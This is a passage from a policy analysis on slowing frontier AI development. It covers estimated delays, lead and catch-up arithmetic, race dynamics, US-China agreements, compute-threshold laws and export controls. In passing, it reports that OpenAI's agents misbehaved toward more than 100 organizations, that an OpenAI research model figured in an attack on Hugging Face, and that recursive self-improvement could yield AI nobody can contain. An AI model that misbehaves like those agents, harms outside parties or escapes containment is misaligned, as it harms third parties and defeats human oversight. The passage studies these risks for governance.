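Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That objection is strong because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable.

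Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

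### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI will speed up AI research. Two sets of authors used it to estimate what Anthropic's measures would achieve: Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

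| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
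| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. The total delay is still far less than a year because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the one they can't use yet.

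The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the numbers are. If AI contributes less to AI research than the model assumes, a waiting period would delay progress less, though there would also be less runaway acceleration to prevent.

Some critics find the commitments absurdly small. Häggström had earlier compared pacing to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After seeing the 14-day commitment, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of models separate today's from the dangerous ones, a 14-day wait for each totals only 12 weeks. Lifland is less critical and says a company can at least use the wait to practise the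 technique. That seems the best reason to welcome the wait, since by the Project's own model it gains very little time.

### Whether followers would catch up

Short delays don't put much of a lead at risk, but long ones might. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and run at half speed for a year, while the followers continue at full speed. The leaders make six months of full-speed progress and the followers make twelve, so the lead disappears.

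That assumes the followers' progress is entirely their own. Suppose instead that half of it comes from the leaders' models and slows down when the leaders do. The followers then make six months of progress by themselves and three with the leaders' help, for a total of nine, which leaves the leaders three months ahead.

More generally, let *L₀* be the lead at the start, *T* the length of the slowdown, *v* the leaders' speed as a fraction of full speed, and *d* the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders. The lead at the end is

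$$L = L_0 - T(1-v)(1-d)$$

The slowdown delays the leaders' arrival at any later capability by *T*(1 − *v*) months. The longest delay they can get before the followers catch up is therefore *L₀*/(1 − *d*). This limit is the same whether they run at half speed for a long time or stop completely for a shorter one.

| Share of followers' progress that depends on leaders | Lead left after a year at half speed | Most delay possible before followers draw level |
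|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 4.5 months | 24 months |

Developers with a six-month lead can therefore get Amodei's extra year or two only if between half and three quarters of the followers' progress depends on the leaders. If the share is smaller, the leaders need a longer lead, or the followers have to slow down as well.

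tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this argument in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*. They ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if the American companies slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones (China's own compute, talent and data) and American-derived ones. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from abroad, practice environments bought from American suppliers, and the help that American models give Chinese researchers.

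Some of the progress that followers derive from American technology would not slow down with the leaders. Smuggled chips work just as well during a pause, and stealing the leaders' newest weights would end their lead at once. Distillation would slow down, because a follower who trains on the answers of another company's model can't easily learn more than that model knows. It is also easier to stop than most of the other channels, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out.

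Blocking distillation would help the leaders more than merely slowing it. If a follower got half of its progress from distillation and lost all of it, it would advance by six months in a year. Leaders at half speed would do the same, and their lead would stay at six months. (Whether anyone can block distillation, or chip smuggling, is a question for export controls.)

### The case that America can afford it

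Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, argues that the United States' advantage in compute matters more than its months-long lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers a multiyear advantage. Pacing, as Parrack uses the term, slows research but doesn't restrict the use of existing models, so the compute stays in use.

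Research speed grows more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. These estimates imply that speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. The American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

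Compute not used for research could also run more AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China has half a unit left to run models, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American developers each used half a unit for research, the ratio would still be 15. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China could field.

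Parrack adds that rushing may not be faster than a steady pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents misbehaved. A slower pace would also leave time to protect the leading developers' model weights. Without better security, a foreign government could steal the weights and erase the lead at once.

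The compute figures are fairly reliable, although Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, puts the American compute advantage at seven to one and the lead in models at six to nine months. It is less clear how much the compute advantage adds to the lead in models. Moonshot nearly caught up with GPT-5 in under six months, using far less training compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate, so a very large advantage in compute has not produced a lead of several years.

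Dependence on the leaders could explain why the followers' lag has stayed at some months instead of growing quickly. If the American developer's own research is 1.9 times as fast, its Chinese counterpart makes only about 53% as much progress by itself. To keep pace, it must get the remaining 47% from elsewhere, and much of that may come from the leaders. This inference is very rough, because it leaves out differences in efficiency and in how quickly each side's compute is growing. But it suggests that the assumption of one half in the catch-up calculation is reasonable, in which case a six-month lead would allow a delay of a little under a year.

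One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. With a nine-to-one American advantage in compute, a developer with a fifth of the American total would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. If that advantage fell to three to one, the same developer would have only 60% as much compute as a pooled Chinese project, so the two problems together are much worse than either alone.

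The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of that lead range from two to ten months, and a follower may keep its best model private, so the leaders could misjudge how much they can safely slow down. A developer with spare compute can speed up again when it notices a follower catching up, but that may be too late if the follower's models are already speeding up its research.

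### Why rivals do not slow down by themselves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the competitive pressure that the employees' statement describes. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

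A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a team's own safe victory is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second best by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can draw level by choosing *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stops cutting corners when the two are equal, so the leader can afford

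$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. A leader whose rival is close behind has to be reckless to win, and hostility between them makes it worse.

Extra teams make a close second more likely. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Number of teams | Each team knows only its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
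| 10 | 64% | 65% |

Adding teams slightly reduces an already small risk if teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter far more than safety does. In all other cases, more competitors increase the danger, and so does knowing more about what the others can do.

The spread of dangerous capabilities looks less alarming in this model than the number of developers suggests. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two developers matters, so a thousand followers several months behind add nothing to the danger. The pressure comes from the few developers nearly level at the front. If they made an agreement, the gap that matters would become their joint lead over the best outsider, and they could all take as much care as that lead allows. Leaving out one strong competitor would shrink that lead, so the agreement would accomplish little.

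In this model, verification can make the race more dangerous by revealing a rival's capabilities. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing how good its unreleased models were. The model is also crude in that it has a single race with one winner, while a real company that loses one round can still sell its products and compete in the next.

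### Agreements that include China

Whether China has to take part depends largely on how much delay safety requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. By the catch-up calculation, a six-month lead would last through even a five-year delay only if 90% of the followers' progress depended on the leaders.

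Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with rules on when American developers may build AI above a given level.

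Another proposal, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is a treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research while still letting people use current, safe AI. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other. With China in the coalition, the strongest developer outside the agreement would be much weaker, so members could delay for far longer. But the agreement would need inspections that neither government has accepted for its AI companies.

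Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Beijing had a reason to object, because the essay combined pacing with tighter export controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) observes that nearly all of the official criticism concerned what Amodei and others say about China rather than pacing itself.

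Outside the government, much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of the idea but did not reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan was feasible. In private, some influential members expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. These views do not show a willingness to sign an agreement, but they make the harsh official statements weaker evidence that negotiations are hopeless.

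President Trump received President Xi in Washington on 24 September, twelve days after the essay came out (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). According to Amodei's second essay, the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would need a channel like this to discuss a suspected violation of a larger agreement, though a hotline does not itself limit anyone's research.

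Export controls make it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but they can also make negotiation harder by supporting the Chinese suspicion that a slowdown is a way to hold China back. Which effect matters more depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Protecting the lead is probably enough for a delay of a few months. A delay of many years needs China's consent, and it would make sense to offer to relax the controls somewhat in return for verified limits.

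### What a slowdown does to defenders

A slowdown could also hurt software defenders, since they benefit from having better models than the attackers. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if defenders' models find each flaw 70% of the time and attackers' models 30%, the attackers succeed 61% of the time. If the leaders stop and the attackers' models catch up to 70%, this rises to 91%.

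The loss is smaller when the best models already find nearly all vulnerabilities. If defenders find 99% of them, attackers who improve from finding 50% to 99% raise their success rate only from 5% to 9%. Defenders are also often limited by how quickly an organization can install fixes, and a slowdown gives them more time before attackers' abilities next jump. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause during which followers continue at full speed, and weakest against pacing that lets defenders use the best existing models.

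A slowdown at the frontier also does not prevent the dangers that leaders' existing models have already made possible. Followers who are six months behind will reach today's frontier in six months, or in eight if half of their progress depends on leaders who have slowed to half speed. A hospital exposed to these dangers would get almost no benefit from the slowdown in the first six months.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, who works for a company that serves such models, accepts this limitation. The biggest danger, on this view, is recursive self-improvement that ends in an AI nobody can contain. Open-weight models aren't capable enough to start it, and developers behind the frontier lack the compute to use them for it. The necessary remedy is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open weights.

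The argument is sound for dangers that depend on the lead, and the author's commercial interest doesn't change that. But it is incomplete. The criminals behind this autumn's attacks used cheap open models, so those models are already harming victims, though this is a smaller problem than losing control of a superintelligence. And if frontier development stopped while followers continued, the followers would eventually catch up, and a pause that began with a few companies would then have to cover the developers of open-weight models too.

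### Who should set the pace

Most of these proposals come from the companies that would have to follow them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when the essay appeared. The proposed rules would require other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has.

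Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what the employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the employees, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

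METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, which a bank could not do to its regulator. But METR still disagreed publicly with part of Anthropic's risk report, so its access had not stopped it from criticizing the company.

Amodei's November principles partly address Karpf's criticism, since they would give evaluators a legal right to be present and let the government block training as well as releases. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with that law. A company that only wanted to shape its own regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz agrees with both proposals but objects to Anthropic's broader strategy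 of leading the field to improve everyone's standards, because it encourages rivals to race too.

The American government has already shown that it can stop a leading developer from selling its models. In June, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. But much of the danger that pacing addresses arises before a model is sold, while a company is training it or using it privately for research, and officials can't order a halt to work they don't know about. Mandatory evaluators would therefore have to report to the government as well as to the company.

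## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

Officials need a rule for deciding which developers to question about their training runs. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute for this. A developer takes on extra legal duties if training its model uses more than a fixed number of operations.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists four advantages of basing rules on training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold affects only the few developers with a lot of money, not universities or small companies.

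There are two ways to calculate it. One uses the hardware:

$$C = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, typically 20% to 60%. The other way uses the model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

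Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training took 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second, which would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. The two calculations agree if the chips ran at a little over a third of their peak speed. According to Erben and colleagues, the methods differ by a factor of two at most, much less than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

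A regulator can compare the two figures to catch a developer that under-reports, but one that reports nothing is harder to catch. Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers, but they doubt that regulators can verify everything without new laws or international agreements. These methods work best on the leaders, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than one of 2,048, the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

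### The laws at the end of 2026

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
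| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, and can then try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. In that version, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

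Many people think a change to the threshold is overdue. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the current one within months. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Mills' *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) notes that this did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August.

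The New York law covers companies that train models and make them available in the state, but not companies that only host other developers' models or build on them. An American cloud company that serves a Chinese open-weight model therefore has no duties under it. Fines for failing to report or reporting false information start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeated violations. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on compute. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could be prime targets for the federal government, because President Trump has directed agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

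### Finding the leaders or finding every dangerous model

Officials can use a training-compute threshold both to find the developers at the frontier and learn early what is coming, and to find every model with a given dangerous capability. When a capability first appears, in one enormous model, the same threshold works for both. But the first use depends only on claim (b), that few developers lead, while the second depends on claim (a), that few have the capability.

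Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with *C₀* FLOP, and the compute needed for it halves every *h* months. It falls below a threshold *T* after

$$t = h \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{C_0}{T}\right)\ \text{months}$$

If *C₀* is 10^26, *T* is 10^25 and *h* is eight months, then *t* is 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months. From then on, a developer can train a model with this capability without reaching the EU threshold.

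The American threshold of 10^26 is less durable. A capability that first appears just above it can fall below it after a slight improvement in training efficiency. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 falls below the threshold after about 19 months. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are faster than that. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the 27 months shrink to 15.

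A regulator could keep lowering the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. But it would have to keep raising the threshold if the rule is to cover only the leaders, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. The table assumes that the largest run initially uses 10^26 FLOP and that the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months.

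| Years later | Largest training run | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | Threshold that still catches the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 300, so no single number can do both jobs.

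If the threshold stays where it is, it will still catch the leaders' largest models, but it will also catch a growing number of others, and regulators can examine only so many. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. They recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and aim to catch only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

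Diffusion is a much bigger problem for finding dangerous models, because a fixed threshold misses more of them each year. The models it misses take little compute to train, so many actors can train them. Lowering the threshold would also cover old, inefficient models that used a lot of compute but can't do anything dangerous, so the regulator might need a further rule about when a model was trained. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and would address diffusion by other means.

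In software, a model that falls below the compute threshold may matter less by then, because companies will have had 27 months to fix the flaws it can find. The delay helps much less in biology.

### The case for a first filter and the case against

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They propose using compute as an initial filter to decide which models officials examine more closely, and using other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what developers must do about the risks. The threshold then doesn't need to be very accurate, because a harmless model that crosses it only goes through one unnecessary assessment. The EU rule works partly like this, since a developer can contest the presumption, though it must notify the Commission either way.

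In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Nobody has shown that danger jumps at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Small models can also outperform larger ones. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released seven months earlier with more than twenty times as many parameters. Llama was trained with about a fifth as much compute, by the 6*ND* formula.

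This is a strong objection to using compute to find every dangerous model. Officials can test and clear a harmless model that a compute filter catches, but they never test a dangerous model that it misses. The objection is much weaker if the purpose is to find out who is training the largest models, because then it doesn't matter that last year's largest has fallen behind. Hooker's own proposals point in this direction. They include a threshold that moves with the compute of other recent models, combined with other measures of risk.

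One possible compromise is to set a lower threshold for a single field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold made sense because specialized models can be dangerous even with little training compute, but it would have become outdated as fast as any other.

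### Abilities that add little to the count

A developer can also make a model more capable while hardly changing its training compute, such as by letting it work longer on each problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if progress comes more from this method and less from larger training runs, a threshold on training compute becomes a weaker guide to what a system can do in use. GPT-5.3 Codex, for instance, improved with no further training when testers gave it more tokens.

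Abilities that need a lot of inference compute cost money every time they are used, so governments and large companies can use them more easily than individuals can. Thresholds based on training compute therefore understate what rich users can do with a model more than what hobbyists can do with it.

California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning along with the original training run, but a given amount of compute may add much more ability in one stage of training than in another. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pretraining. They worry that developers could eventually keep an old base model and improve it with little extra compute, so that ability rises while the total barely changes. Compute thresholds would then be useless even for finding the leaders. In 2025 they saw no sign of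 this, because the largest training runs were still growing.

When a model is trained by distillation, much of the relevant compute is used to train or run someone else's model. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a stronger model uses to help train a particular weaker one, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers for a student. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total, or 2% of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would leave out even that 2% if the answers form a dataset that others could reuse. The preamble to the EU law, however, lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

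According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amended version follows California's law and, according to DWT, defines a frontier model only by the 10^26 threshold. New York thus appears to have dropped the distillation provision, the one most likely to apply to followers.

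### Which models cross the thresholds

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so there are reasonable estimates for only some models.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | American threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open | 4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Open | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 7 × 10^25 (speculative) | Above | Below |
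| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Llama is the oldest model in the table and the only open-weight one above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. The figure for DeepSeek comes from the 6*ND* formula, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

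The design of the Chinese models helps explain why they are below both thresholds. Each is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward training compute. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It would have had to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate implies about 30 trillion.

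Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5, yet the presumption in EU law applies to GPT-5 and not to Kimi. For a regulator who wants to find the leaders, that is roughly the right result. For one who wants to find everyone with GPT-5's abilities, it is a failure, and it happened in less than six months instead of 27. (The Commission could still designate Kimi by a separate decision.)

If the estimate for GPT-5 is correct, one of the best models of 2025 was below the threshold in the American laws. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above 10^26 FLOP, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for GPT-5. A compute threshold can therefore fail even to identify a leading developer if that developer improves its models without using more compute in its largest training run.

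### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Trigger | Finding the leaders | Finding every dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Mostly works, but catches a growing crowd | Misses more models each year |
| Threshold that rises with the frontier | Works if developers declare their largest runs | Misses even more |
| Company's revenue or spending | Works for established companies | Misses small developers |
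| List of named companies | Works until a newcomer catches up | Misses everyone not on the list |
| Capability test | Works, but only once there is a model to test | Works if somebody tests every model |

A threshold could rise automatically if it were set at a fixed share of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. Erben and colleagues point out that this would make it hard for developers to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold through what it disclosed. Announcing a very large run, for example, would raise the threshold and exempt the company's rivals from the rules. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous review by a permanent body of experts, which could also account for improvements in algorithms.

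Rules that apply to whole companies avoid several of the problems with counting operations. A developer can't escape such rules by distilling a model or spreading its work over many small ones, and the rules can cover models used only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only on release would not have covered it. Starting in January, New York will require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

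The law's measure of company size affects which developers it covers. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The amendment replaced this with annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Spending seems the better test, because a start-up with billions from investors could be at the frontier and have no revenue. In both states the company must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, so the revenue test only narrows the group that meets the compute threshold.

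An even simpler approach is to name the companies covered. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" simply means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord recommends internal controls that track a model's dangerous abilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies already followed several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

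The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. It has since become somewhat firmer, as the six companies have agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, 2026). A list of names requires no measurement and includes most frontier developers, so it is a reasonable way to reach the leaders for now, but it leaves out every Chinese developer, including Moonshot and Z.ai.

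Only capability tests address the danger itself. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed combining them with a compute threshold, much as Heim and Koessler had suggested. Every model above the threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed. This is sensible for the leaders' models, but it would miss a model like Kimi K2.5 unless the threshold were very low.

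The federal government's review selects models by testing their capabilities and has no compute threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but they can decline because the order does not authorize any compulsory licence.

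Officials briefed companies on the details in August but did not publish them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a former official who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to release the details. Secrecy is a particular problem for smaller developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

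The review also leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A test of hacking ability could find dangerous models however much compute was used to train them, so it is the right kind of trigger for tracking the spread of capabilities, but the government is applying it only to the leading developers.

Including open models would require separate tests as well as a change to the list. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, explain that officials rely partly on safeguards when they clear a closed model, but users can remove the safeguards from an open one. A capable open model might therefore never pass by the same standard. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop the separate tests now, on the assumption that the safeguards will fail, so that a frightened government has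 options other than a ban.

American regulators can't compel a developer in Beijing to submit a model for review before releasing it, but anyone can test an open-weight model afterwards. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. No one can withdraw the weights by then, but hospitals and software companies can learn from such tests what attackers can now do, which they couldn't learn from the model's training compute.

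## Export controls on chips, models and model access

The American government can't make a developer in Beijing submit a model for testing, but it can use export controls to make it harder for that developer to get chips and models. Export controls are legal limits on what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. American officials have applied them to AI chips and, in June 2026, to two models that Anthropic hosts. They have also written rules for model weights but do not enforce them.

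These controls have at least two aims, though people often argue for them as if they had only one. The first is to keep a rival behind, which helps to keep the lead with a few developers (claim (b)). The second is to limit the spread of capabilities described in claim (a). If Chinese developers stayed eight months behind forever but published everything they made, American companies would keep their lead, but criminals would get each new hacking ability eight months late. By contrast, a rule that persuaded Moonshot to keep its weights private would limit the spread of its models' abilities without slowing the company down.

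### What a shortage of chips limits

A developer short of chips has to choose between training, research and serving customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer has 400,000 advanced chips and another has 100,000. Each uses a quarter of its chips for a single 90-day training run, a quarter for experiments and half for running finished models. A chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. An experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week, and eight chips can run 50 AI agents at once.

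| | 400,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Experiments per year | 5,200 | 1,300 |
| Agents running at once | 1,250,000 | 312,500 |

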